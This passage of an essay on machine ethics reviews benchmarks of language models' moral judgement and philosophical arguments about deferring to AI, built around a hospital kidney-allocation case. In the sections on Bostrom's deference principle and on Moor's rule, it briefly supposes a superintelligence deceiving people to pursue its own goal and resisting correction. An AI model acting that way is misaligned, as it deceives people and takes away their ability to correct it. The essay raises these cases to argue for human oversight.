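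Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on judgements it hadn't seen in training, drawn from the same collection. Its answers matched 92.8% of them, while those of GPT-3, a general-purpose model of the time, matched 60.2%. The researchers call the matching answers "correct", but a match only shows that Delphi predicted what the crowd had said. They accept this when they describe Delphi as a descriptive model of people's ethical judgements. Still, someone who asks whether they may skip work and reads "it's wrong" will probably take the answer as a verdict rather than a prediction of what other people would say.

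*A Word on Machine Ethics* objected to averaging moral opinions and to treating ethics as a test that a model can pass. It also warned researchers not to assume a future in which technology has to rely on automated moral judgements and the people affected have no part in them. A high score for matching the crowd's judgements is no argument for that future. Jiang and colleagues themselves reported that Delphi was inconsistent and had pervasive biases.

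### Marking the reasoning

A verdict of two or three words doesn't show whether a model identified what matters in a case. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (*MoReBench*, 2025) therefore tried to mark models' reasoning instead of their verdicts. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote checklists for 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 items in all. Some dilemmas are domestic, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system makes the decision, such as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

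Each item has a weight from 1 to 3 if a good answer should include it, or from −1 to −3 if a good answer should avoid it. Suppose an expert wrote this checklist for the hospital's two kidney patients, and a model's answer did as follows:

| Item | Weight | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the younger patient's seven years on dialysis | 3 | Yes |
| Mentions that the survival predictions are uncertain | 2 | Yes |
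| Explains how to weigh waiting time against years of life | 3 | No |
| Suggests a practical next step | 1 | Yes |
| Recommends falsifying a patient's records | −3 | No |

The answer gets credit for the three good points it includes and the bad one it avoids, for a score of 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9 out of 12, or 75%. It skips the hardest part of the problem, and it would get the same score whichever patient it recommended.

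Chiu and colleagues wanted the checklists to be neutral between conclusions, because they think many dilemmas have more than one defensible answer. To test the checklists' neutrality, they had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the checklists seem fair to both sides. But if a dilemma has one right answer, a high score doesn't show that a model chose it.

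The experts' best efforts, at around 500 words each, scored far below full marks, so a model's middling score may reflect how many points the checklists contain more than any weakness in its reasoning.

The models in the study included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3. Chiu and colleagues mainly marked the reasoning the models produced before their final answers, with another model, GPT-oss-120b, as the marker. All the models did fairly well at avoiding harmful advice, satisfying between 72% and 85.5% of those items. They did worse on items about weighing considerations against each other, where scores ranged from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for the largest Qwen3 model. Scores on mathematics and programming tests hardly predicted how well a model would do.

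Some of the low scores may be misleading, because companies such as OpenAI tend to release only summaries of their models' reasoning. A model could have considered a point that the summary left out.

In a separate test with 150 dilemmas, each prompt specified which moral theory to apply. The models averaged about 66% with Kant's ethics and 65% with Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, but only 58% with Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% with Gauthier's theory of bargaining. The quality of a model's reasoning might therefore depend on which theory a hospital told it to apply.

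### When models write the checklists

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good answer might include, while the models had to write an answer. Nobody would want an essay on the friend's cooking that worked through more than 20 separate points. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, and measured how much of the philosophers' checklists these captured:

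| Model | Captured by its checklist | Score of its free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first three were leading models at release, though newer ones have since replaced them. Their checklists included many considerations missing from their answers, so the earlier scores were poor evidence that models fail to identify what matters in a moral problem.

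The last four models are much smaller and older, and their checklists were nearly as good. Llama 3.1 8B even beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models are almost as good at moral reasoning as the best ones, or writing a checklist doesn't require much of it. The second seems more likely to me. A medical student could list waiting time, survival, need and fairness for any kidney case and still rank the patients badly because she gave one factor far too much weight. A lenient marker may also count general items as covering a lot of specific ones. We could test this by marking a checklist that a model had written for a different dilemma and seeing how much it covered by accident.

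Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a checklist and writing a good answer are different tasks. They think a checklist shows a model's knowledge, while an answer shows whether the model can organise that knowledge into a sensible argument. They also say checklists can't establish whether a model's recommendation really follows from its reasoning.

They also found fault with the philosophers' checklists. The instructions had said that each item should reflect what most good answers would include and shouldn't be tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 5,043 of the 11,450 items (44%) broke this rule. It proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. With the new items, the average score of 13 models' free answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

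GPT-5.4 helped rewrite an exam that it then took, but it doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since all 13 models gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. A bigger problem is that general items are easier to satisfy than specific ones, so scores would probably have risen even if the original items had been fine. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so the exam may no longer be much use for finding out which of them has better judgement.

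The models' checklists also included points that the philosophers had missed. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's checklist and 2,542 only in a philosopher's. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Those are good practice in any essay, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some people wouldn't count them as moral considerations. On consequences, harms and benefits, the counts were close, with 878 extra points from the models and 917 from the philosophers.

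### Irrelevant stories and awkward wording

Good judgement also requires ignoring what doesn't matter. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated stories before moral dilemmas, linking the two with the word "Later". The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). Some dilemmas were hard, while others had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them.

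Unpleasant stories affected Llama 3.2 3B the most, lowering its average probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percentage points in the obvious cases. The same model was the smallest in Zhu and Lazar's comparison, where it captured 81% of the philosophers' points. So a model can identify what matters in a case and still be less likely to choose the moral action after an unpleasant story.

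The effect on Llama wasn't purely emotional, since pleasant and neutral stories also made its choices worse. Perhaps any extra text impairs such a small model. GPT-4.1, the only large model that Shaw and colleagues tested, was affected much less. Unpleasant stories made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral action in the obvious cases, but had no significant effect on its judgements of other people's behaviour. One test of those judgements used questions from the Norm Bank, which Delphi's developers had compiled. On that test, Qwen3-4B, another small model, became over 20 percentage points more likely to call an action wrong.

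Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and it made the problem worse for two of the small models. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect of these details but didn't remove it. In one example, after reading about a roommate who didn't value cleanliness, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood and act accordingly. It was predicting what an annoyed person would do, although the question was what to do. Models trained on human writing can easily make this mistake, because stories about a bad day often do lead up to bad behaviour.

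Irrelevant details may sway people too. In some experiments, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute how much such experiments show. A model that responds to irrelevant details isn't necessarily worse than a tired doctor. But a hospital can remove many of these details by having a person or program collect the facts and give the model only those that bear on the decision. Shaw and colleagues suggest something similar.

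Somebody still has to decide which details are irrelevant, and this is sometimes a moral question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that adds vivid accounts of the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve. If the younger patient's file described her nausea and exhaustion after dialysis, a model might become more inclined to help her, either because these details show how bad the wait is or just because the file is better written. To find out which, we could describe both patients' suffering equally vividly and see whether the preference remained.

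A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models such as GPT-4o with people. The models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did, and most of them leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. Such a model might say "no" when a doctor asks whether the older patient should get the kidney, and "no" again when she asks about the younger one. She would notice the problem only if she asked both questions, which is easy to do.

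According to Zhu and Lazar, Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that raters judged the models' moral reasoning to be as good as people's or better under favourable conditions, but that irrelevant details could still shift the models' judgements. A model may therefore perform better on a test case that contains only relevant details than it would in a hospital, where a patient's file contains many irrelevant ones.

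### One answer for every hospital

A model's moral judgements can correlate closely with people's and still be far from them. Suppose people rate the wrongness of three acts as 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, while a model rates them 5, 6 and 7. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, but the model condemns acts that people consider minor. Grizzard and colleagues (2025) argued that a high correlation similarly hides stable and substantial biases in ChatGPT's moral judgements.

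Models can also agree with the majority too consistently. In one of their kidney experiments, Dickerson and colleagues gave people and models the same 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and ran each model 60 times. People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most varied of the models. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. Further training on people's choices made them more likely to express indecision, but their uncertainty still didn't fully match people's.

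This may not be a fault. Asking one model the same question 60 times is more like asking one doctor 60 times than like asking 60 doctors, and we would worry about a doctor who kept changing her mind. But a model can replace many doctors at once. Suppose that in cases like the hospital's, 60% of doctors would choose the older patient and 40% the younger. If 100 hospitals each face such a case and a doctor decides at each one, about 40 of the younger patients will get a kidney. If all the hospitals use the same model and it always gives the majority's answer, none of the younger patients will. Even if the majority is right, using the model turns a close question into a fixed rule, and a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital will get the same answer.

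### Performance and competence

According to Zhu and Lazar, Haas and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* that acceptable answers don't establish moral competence, and that we don't yet have evidence of real moral understanding. A student can perform well without being competent by memorising last year's model answers. A language model could do the same, since it has read far more such answers than any student, including many discussions of well-known dilemmas.

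In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that this is the wrong standard for deciding whether to use a model. He assumes that language models have no moral understanding, and thinks they should be judged in practice by whether they reliably behave as a good human agent would, respond to relevant facts, accept correction and give reasons that people can assess. Those reasons needn't describe how the model reached its answer.

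The two positions are closer than they look, because Brophy's proposal depends on the model being reliable. The student's lack of competence matters mainly because she will fail when the questions change. A hospital could test a model for the same failure by changing the facts of its cases. The model's ranking should be able to change when a relevant fact changes, as Delphi's answers about the bear did, but not when only an irrelevant one changes, as Llama's answers did. A model that passed thousands of such tests might still understand nothing, but that would be much less of a practical problem. The tests so far cover few models and mostly short, artificial cases, so we can't assume that kind of reliability yet.

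### How people rate a model's advice

Many people are impressed by the moral advice they get from language models. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

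An earlier experiment used a version of the moral Turing test, which Stahl had thought no computer would pass soon. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on most qualities. They then guessed the source more accurately than chance, so GPT-4 failed to pass as human, possibly because its evaluations seemed better than a person's.

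These are real achievements, since advice that people find thoughtful may help them think. But a high rating for correctness in such a survey shows only that the raters believed the advice was correct. Suppose GPT-4o wrote one letter advising the hospital to choose the younger patient and another advising it to choose the older, and raters gave both 6 out of 7 for correctness. The letters can't both be correct unless the two patients have equal claims. Raters who share a prejudice will also give high marks to advice that agrees with it.

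Style probably influences the ratings too. Models write fluently, politely and with apparent concern, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that such language makes people perceive a mind behind it, much as they see faces in clouds. A better test of the raters would have a model argue as well as it could for a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects on reflection. If the ratings barely fell, we would know that they mostly measured the writing.

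### Human judgement as the standard

Each of these scores compares a model's judgements with those of crowdworkers, philosophers or survey participants. When those people disagree, somebody has to choose among their answers. Schuster and Kilov make this point about MedEthEx, which needed one definite answer for each training case and so couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. They argue that such a program at best approximates what its own trainer would advise, and that other ethicists may reject the trainer's principles or even the whole framework.

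Using millions of people instead of one ethicist doesn't remove the problem. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine. For each one, he measured how strongly nine factors, such as age, sex and social status, influenced its choices, and calculated its distance from the average human participant. Larger models were closer. If D is the distance and S is the size of the model, then roughly

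D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people in its moral judgements, because 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79. Models that reason before answering were also closer, especially the small ones.

Takemoto judges models' answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas by how closely they match human preferences, because the dilemmas have no objective answer. But if the participants favoured people of high social status on average, a model that ignored status would score lower, even though most people also choose to ignore status when a survey lets them. Takemoto's result is good evidence that larger models are better at predicting the participants' preferences, but not that they make better moral judgements.

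A score of this kind can't show that a model has better judgement than the people who set the standard. Suppose respectable people in a slave-owning society had written a checklist for a dispute about a plantation, and left out what the enslaved people wanted. A model that mentioned those wishes would have received no credit for it.

Tests of consistency rely less on human judgement about the right answer. Suppose a model chooses which patient in each of 100 pairs should get a kidney, then chooses again with an irrelevant story added, and reverses itself on 30 pairs. If one patient in each pair has the stronger claim, at least 30 of its 200 answers must be wrong, even if we don't know which. People still have to agree that the story is irrelevant, but that is usually easier than agreeing who should get the kidney. Passing the test doesn't show that a model's answers are right, since a model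 that always put the older patient first, whatever the other facts, would never contradict itself.

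## Should people defer to a machine whose moral judgements are good?

If the hospital's doctors came to believe that a computer ranked patients better than they did, they would have to decide whether to follow it. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist whom Moor criticised, thought that in some matters people should refuse to do so even then. He had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. Users confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy with programs like it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, was partly a reaction to this. *The Limits of Computation* connects his experience with ELIZA to his view that human thought can't be reduced to logical functions.

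Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it, deciding is a kind of computation that somebody can program, while choosing requires judgement, which includes emotions and other non-mathematical factors. Weizenbaum thought computers lack the compassion and wisdom to choose. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question "a monstrous obscenity".

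Moor also argued that a well-informed outsider can be competent. Weizenbaum had said that a computer would always decide on bases that no human being should accept, and Moor asked what he meant by "bases". If he meant the computer's internal workings, these will probably differ from ours in any machine that decides better than we do, which is no objection to using it. If he meant the justifications it gives, they could be excellent. A computer judge might cite detailed precedents or work out a superb theory of justice. Moor thinks this may never happen, but he says Weizenbaum has not shown that it is impossible.

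Weizenbaum could still argue from what people owe each other. A defendant may want a judge who knows what it is to be afraid of prison, and a patient who doesn't get the kidney may want to hear it from somebody who could need one too. This is a good reason to have a person there to explain and listen, but a weaker reason to let that person make worse choices, since few patients with the stronger claim would rather have a human being wrongly refuse them than a computer rightly pick them. Weizenbaum's distinction also permits more computing than his examples suggest, because people have still done the choosing if a committee chooses the weights and a computer adds up the points.

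### Moor's maxims and his own rule

Moor considers three general limits on computers and rejects them all. One is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make themselves. This has some merit, because a computer that told us which shoe to put on first would be a meaningless intrusion, however competent. But if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than doctors, the doctors' wish to make them wouldn't justify the extra deaths.

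Another possible limit is to bar computers from making any decision that people make more competently. Moor replies that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring or dangerous that we should accept slightly worse decisions to spare people from it.

It might be right to stop people from overriding a computer when their doing so makes things worse, even though a human override is the most tempting limit to insist on. Moor imagines a future in which computers drive much more safely than people, and accidents rise sharply whenever people take back control. Overriding the computer could also do harm at the hospital. Suppose the computer ranks 90 out of 100 pairs of patients correctly, and the doctors overrule it on 20 of them. If it was wrong about six of those 20 and right about 14, the doctors correct six mistakes and make 14 new ones, so the number of correct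 rankings falls from 90 to 82. Overruling helps only if the doctors are right in more than half of the cases where they do it.

But counting wrongly ranked patients, unlike counting road deaths, requires first deciding which rankings are wrong. An override also protects against unexpected faults, like the one in the program that ranked patients partly by the number of letters in their files. Moor's example shows that the limit could have exceptions, but the hospital would struggle to prove that it was one.

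Moor concludes that we should treat computer decision making as a means, and use it wherever it serves our goals and values better. He therefore accepts only one prohibition, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which take priority. His examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. He argues that, by definition, we have nothing more basic by which to judge these values. Computers are supposed to serve our purposes, so we shouldn't let them switch to others, such as their own welfare at our expense.

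Moor thinks his rule would hardly restrict computers, because people rarely change their basic values. But it would restrict them a great deal at the hospital. Although everyone there wants patients to live long and to be spared years of suffering on dialysis, they disagree about which matters more. That is a question about priorities, which his rule leaves to people.

### If our values are mistaken

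Moor's rule against letting computers decide our basic values would also protect values that are mistaken. Plantation owners in 1800 could have argued, as he does, that we want computers to work for our ends, and concluded that a computer must never decide that slavery should stop.

Moor could answer that the owners already had values that condemned slavery, such as reducing suffering, but failed to apply them to the people they enslaved. A computer that applied those values properly would not be changing them. Many moral reforms fit this description, but it isn't always clear whether a reform applies an old value or introduces a new one. If an owner sincerely believed that only his own people's suffering mattered, a computer that counted everyone's suffering would be introducing a new one.

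We can also judge even a basic value by our other values and by our convictions about particular cases, as Rawls did in reflective equilibrium. A computer could therefore criticise our basic values without bringing in any of its own. Moor's rule would allow this, because it only denies the computer the authority to act on the criticism. His distinction between the ability to decide and the power to decide is a better defence of the rule than the argument he gives.

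Another good reason for caution is that people might not notice a machine's mistake about basic values, or might notice too late. If a computer miscalculates survival times, doctors will see patients dying sooner than it predicted. If it adopts a bad value and has the power to act on it, it will judge the results by that same value and find nothing wrong. People with bad values have this problem too, though. The argument also depends on how well we can check a machine, so it supports waiting to let machines decide basic values better than it supports Moor's view that they never should.

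### Delegating the premises

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He argues that if moral questions have correct answers that we can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately than we can. We could then delegate many decisions to it. If we didn't know how to compare two outcomes, we could ask it to estimate how we would have compared them after thinking for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence.

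Bostrom proposed a general principle of epistemic deference in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, the principle is that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

Anyone who accepts that a machine is more likely to be right about the kidney, but still prefers their own opinion, needs a reason other than accuracy. But it is hard to know that the machine is more likely to be right. A superintelligence could show that it understands physics by predicting the results of experiments, but we have no such test for its moral beliefs. It could also know what is right without caring about it. Bostrom himself describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might know exactly what morality requires and still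 tell us whatever would lead to more paperclips.

Suppose a committee gets 70% of moral questions right. It thinks there is an 80% chance that a machine is trustworthy and would get 95% right, and a 20% chance that the machine has bad goals and would get only 20% right. The machine's expected accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%

so deferring looks better. For a single kidney, it probably is. But a society that deferred about everything would be taking a 20% chance of getting most moral questions wrong, under a machine that might prevent anyone from correcting it. The higher average would be a poor reason to take that risk.

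Bostrom doesn't think people can delegate everything either. Somebody must choose the superintelligence's top goal before it starts, and he recommends friendliness towards all humans and probably many other sentient creatures. He expects a friendly superintelligence to stay friendly, because someone who cares about you won't try to become someone who wants to hurt you. By the same reasoning, if its designers got the goal slightly wrong, it would keep the wrong goal.

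In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) looks for a goal that would let a machine correct its designers' moral mistakes. He complains that people who propose moral principles for AI never seem to ask what will happen if they chose the wrong ones. He suggests a superintelligence should start by acting on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we want to be. He thinks the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

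In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky then extends the idea from Fred's knowledge to his character. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred wouldn't include killing Steve for him.

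The superintelligence would work out such wishes for everyone, including how people would influence each other as they learned, and act where the wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. If people's wishes turned out to be too unpredictable, the machine should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

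People who disagree about morality might still accept this method. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into a machine, but both could agree to let the machine work out the mass from the evidence.

A machine that followed Yudkowsky's proposal might not break Moor's rule, because it would act on what our basic values would become rather than replace them with its own. If it predicted that the plantation owners would be ashamed of slavery once they understood it better, it could oppose slavery on their behalf. Whether that counts as deciding their values for them depends on whether "their values" means the ones they have now or the ones they would reach.

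The method still needs moral premises about which changes to a person count as improvements. An owner might wish he were more ruthless, and a machine that imagined him as the person he wanted to be would then make his values worse. Yudkowsky hopes to reduce this problem by having the machine work out how people's extrapolated selves would want it to extrapolate. But he accepts that the machine needs a reasonably good method to do this in the first place. Even if everyone would want something after enough thought, we need another premise to conclude that it is right. Yudkowsky replies that "right" roughly means what everyone would want after enough thought. A moral realist who thinks that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes would disagree.

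The method might also fail to answer the hospital's question. According to Arbital, the machine should leave a matter alone where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. Well-informed people would presumably all want to avoid wasting kidneys. But if, after centuries of thought, they still disagreed about how to weigh waiting time against survival, the machine would have to return that question to the committee.

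Suppose instead that the machine predicts the committee would eventually favour the younger patient, but the committee hears the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky thinks the committee's answer should settle the matter if a person made the prediction, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too ready to interfere in each other's lives "for their own good". He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. But nobody could check a prediction about what the committee would believe after centuries of thought. Arbital describes the proposal as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at building such a machine.

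### Moral understanding and other people's risk

A doctor faces a smaller version of the superintelligence problem when she trusts the moral judgement of a computer, or a colleague, more than her own. Moral deference means accepting a moral judgement because a trusted source holds it, without seeing the reasons oneself. Many people who happily defer to others about infections feel uneasy about deferring on questions of right and wrong.

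The British philosopher Alison Hills defended this unease in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat. A reliable friend tells her it is wrong, and Eleanor believes this without thinking about it further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding. This involves being able to follow an explanation of why it is wrong, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Hills argues that we need this understanding to justify ourselves to other people and to do the right thing for the right reasons. She accepts that we can ask for advice, as long as we think it through for ourselves.

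Suppose the computer recommends treating the younger of two patients, and the doctor complies without knowing why. If the older patient asks for a reason, the doctor can only tell him that the computer is usually right. If next week's patients differ in a way that nobody has entered into the computer, she won't know whether the difference matters.

In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), the philosopher David Enoch replies to arguments like Hills's. He accepts that deferring can be bad for the person who defers, but points out that other people may suffer from their mistakes. In his main example, a man has to judge whether his country's latest war is justified. The man has wrongly supported earlier wars, while a friend judged them correctly from the start. If he relies on his own judgement, he is more likely to support an unjust war, and its victims could reasonably complain that he should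 have listened to his friend.

The hospital's patients could make the same complaint. Suppose one patient in each pair has the stronger claim to a kidney, and the doctor identifies that patient 70% of the time and the computer 85%. If the doctor relied on her own judgement, about 15 more patients would lose out unfairly for every 100 kidneys, and it would not comfort them that she was developing her moral understanding.

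Enoch seems right about urgent decisions like this one. But the doctor's understanding also matters to her patients, because without it she is less likely to notice when the computer goes wrong. She could follow its advice tonight, while the kidney is still usable, and find out the reasons tomorrow. A committee that spends years writing the rules has time to understand the reasons first.

Enoch's example also suggests a way to check whether an adviser is reliable without already knowing the right answers. The man came to agree with his friend about the earlier wars once he could see them more clearly. The hospital could record the cases where its doctors disagree with the computer, and ask them to reconsider those cases six months later without telling them who had favoured which patient. If they usually came round to the computer's view, that would be some evidence for deferring to it. The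 doctors would have to reconsider without reading the computer's arguments, because otherwise the test might only measure how persuasive those arguments were. Existing tests of language models don't establish this kind of reliability, so Enoch's argument doesn't yet require a doctor to defer to one.

### Replacing a judgement or adding to it

A doctor who trusts a computer could let its answer replace her own reasons or count it as one reason among others. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) compares these approaches, mainly for factual questions in fields such as medicine and finance. Philosophers call the first approach preemptionism. The usual argument for it is that if the computer has a better track record than the doctor, giving any weight to her own view may only make her less accurate.

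Suppose the computer is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, and they make their mistakes independently. Before hearing from either of them, we have no reason to favour one patient. The computer then picks the younger patient and the doctor picks the older. The odds that the younger patient has the stronger claim are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9

which is a probability of about 79%. The doctor should still follow the computer, but with less confidence than if she had ignored her own view. If two equally reliable colleagues independently agree with her, the odds become

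(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7)³ ≈ 0.7

and the older patient is now more likely to have the stronger claim, with a probability of about 59%. If the doctors had all replaced their own judgements with the computer's, they would have lost this evidence.

As with a majority vote, the calculation fails if the doctors share a prejudice. It also fails if the computer learned from their past decisions. And it assumes that people weigh evidence correctly, so a doctor who greatly overrates her own judgement may do better to set it aside.

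Lange has other reasons for treating a machine's answer as one reason among several. People may assume that a successful machine has already considered everything they know. If they can't see how it reached its answer, they give up their own reasons and get none in return. Experts who only pass on its answers may also lose the skill to check them. He proposes that users defer to a system that has proved itself more reliable, but withhold or reconsider their deference if:

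- the question is outside the field in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to replacement than it sounds. If none of the conditions applies, the user defers and gives no further weight to any of her reasons that the system has already considered.

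Lange thinks few current systems meet his standards, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. The standards are even harder to meet for moral questions, because there is no agreed set of right answers for validating a model. The doctor may also know something that the model wasn't given, such as why the younger patient's file is so thin. A doctor who followed Lange's conditions might defer to a well-tested system on how long each patient will live, but she would hardly ever defer to a system on which patient has the stronger claim.

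### Adam and the app

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that reliability is the wrong standard for moral advice. He imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, but he has left no instructions. Adam loves him and doesn't know what to do. He downloads an app that can predict very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

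Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference. Anyone could do Brian's calculation for him, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam comes to think he made the wrong choice, he will feel remorse for what he did, and it won't console him that the app was the best available.

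Sparrow accepts that Adam could ask other people for advice, but thinks the value of advice depends on who gives it. The same words can be profound from someone who has lived through such a decision and banal on a tea towel. A machine can advise us at most in the way a book can, because it hasn't lived a life that could give its words this authority and has no face or body that would help us tell whether it was wise or glib.

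Adam's behaviour is disturbing, but perhaps mostly because he hardly thinks. He would seem less shallow if he had argued with the app all night, or used it to work out what to ask the doctors. If he had obeyed a wise old friend just as quickly, he would seem nearly as bad. Adam is still responsible for what he does, but that gives him a reason to look for good advice wherever he can find it.

Sparrow's point about life history is most convincing when the advice draws on experience. A patient who says that the seventh year of dialysis is unbearable has knowledge from experience that a model repeating her words lacks. Still, the model would pass on part of what she knows, and a committee that had never met a dialysis patient could learn from it.

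A son's decision about his father should be personal in a way that the allocation of kidneys should not. The hospital tries to make sure the result doesn't depend on which doctor is on duty. If the younger patient's sister offered her a kidney, Sparrow's argument would give the patient a good reason not to let an app decide whether to accept it. His argument is weaker against using a computer to rank strangers.

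### Advisers that use the user's own values

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a machine that would leave more of the moral judgement to its user. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, published online in 2017, they start from the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial and consistent. Their adviser would come as close to this ideal as a machine can, except that it would take its moral principles from the user.

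A doctor could tell the machine that waiting time matters most to her and that patients' drinking shouldn't count. It would gather the facts and report which patient her principles favoured. It might also point out that she had ranked a similar pair the other way last month. She could then change her decision, revise her principles or ignore the advice.

A machine that applied the doctor's own principles would keep to Moor's rule, and it could improve her understanding by showing her what those principles imply. But it could help a prejudiced doctor apply his prejudice more thoroughly. Its designers could prevent this by ruling out some values, though they would then be relying on their own. Most people can't state their principles precisely enough for a machine to apply, so it would have to ask them questions, and its questions could influence their answers. It is also unclear why a doctor's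 personal principles should determine what happens to her patients.

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant modelled on Socrates, which would help users examine their reasons without giving them an answer. Hills would probably prefer this, since users would have to reach their own conclusions. The assistant would be less useful to a doctor who had to choose which patient to treat within the hour.

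### How people respond to a machine's advice

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested how much a chatbot's advice affects people's moral judgements. They asked ChatGPT more than once whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. They then had 767 Americans read one of these answers before judging a dilemma about a runaway trolley that would kill five people. In one version, somebody could switch the trolley to a track where it would kill one person instead. In the other, somebody could push a stranger off a bridge to stop it. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from a chatbot and others that it came from a human moral adviser.

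Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice in favour of it, and less acceptable after reading advice against it. Knowing that a chatbot had written the advice made little difference. In one dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's judgement. Yet 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

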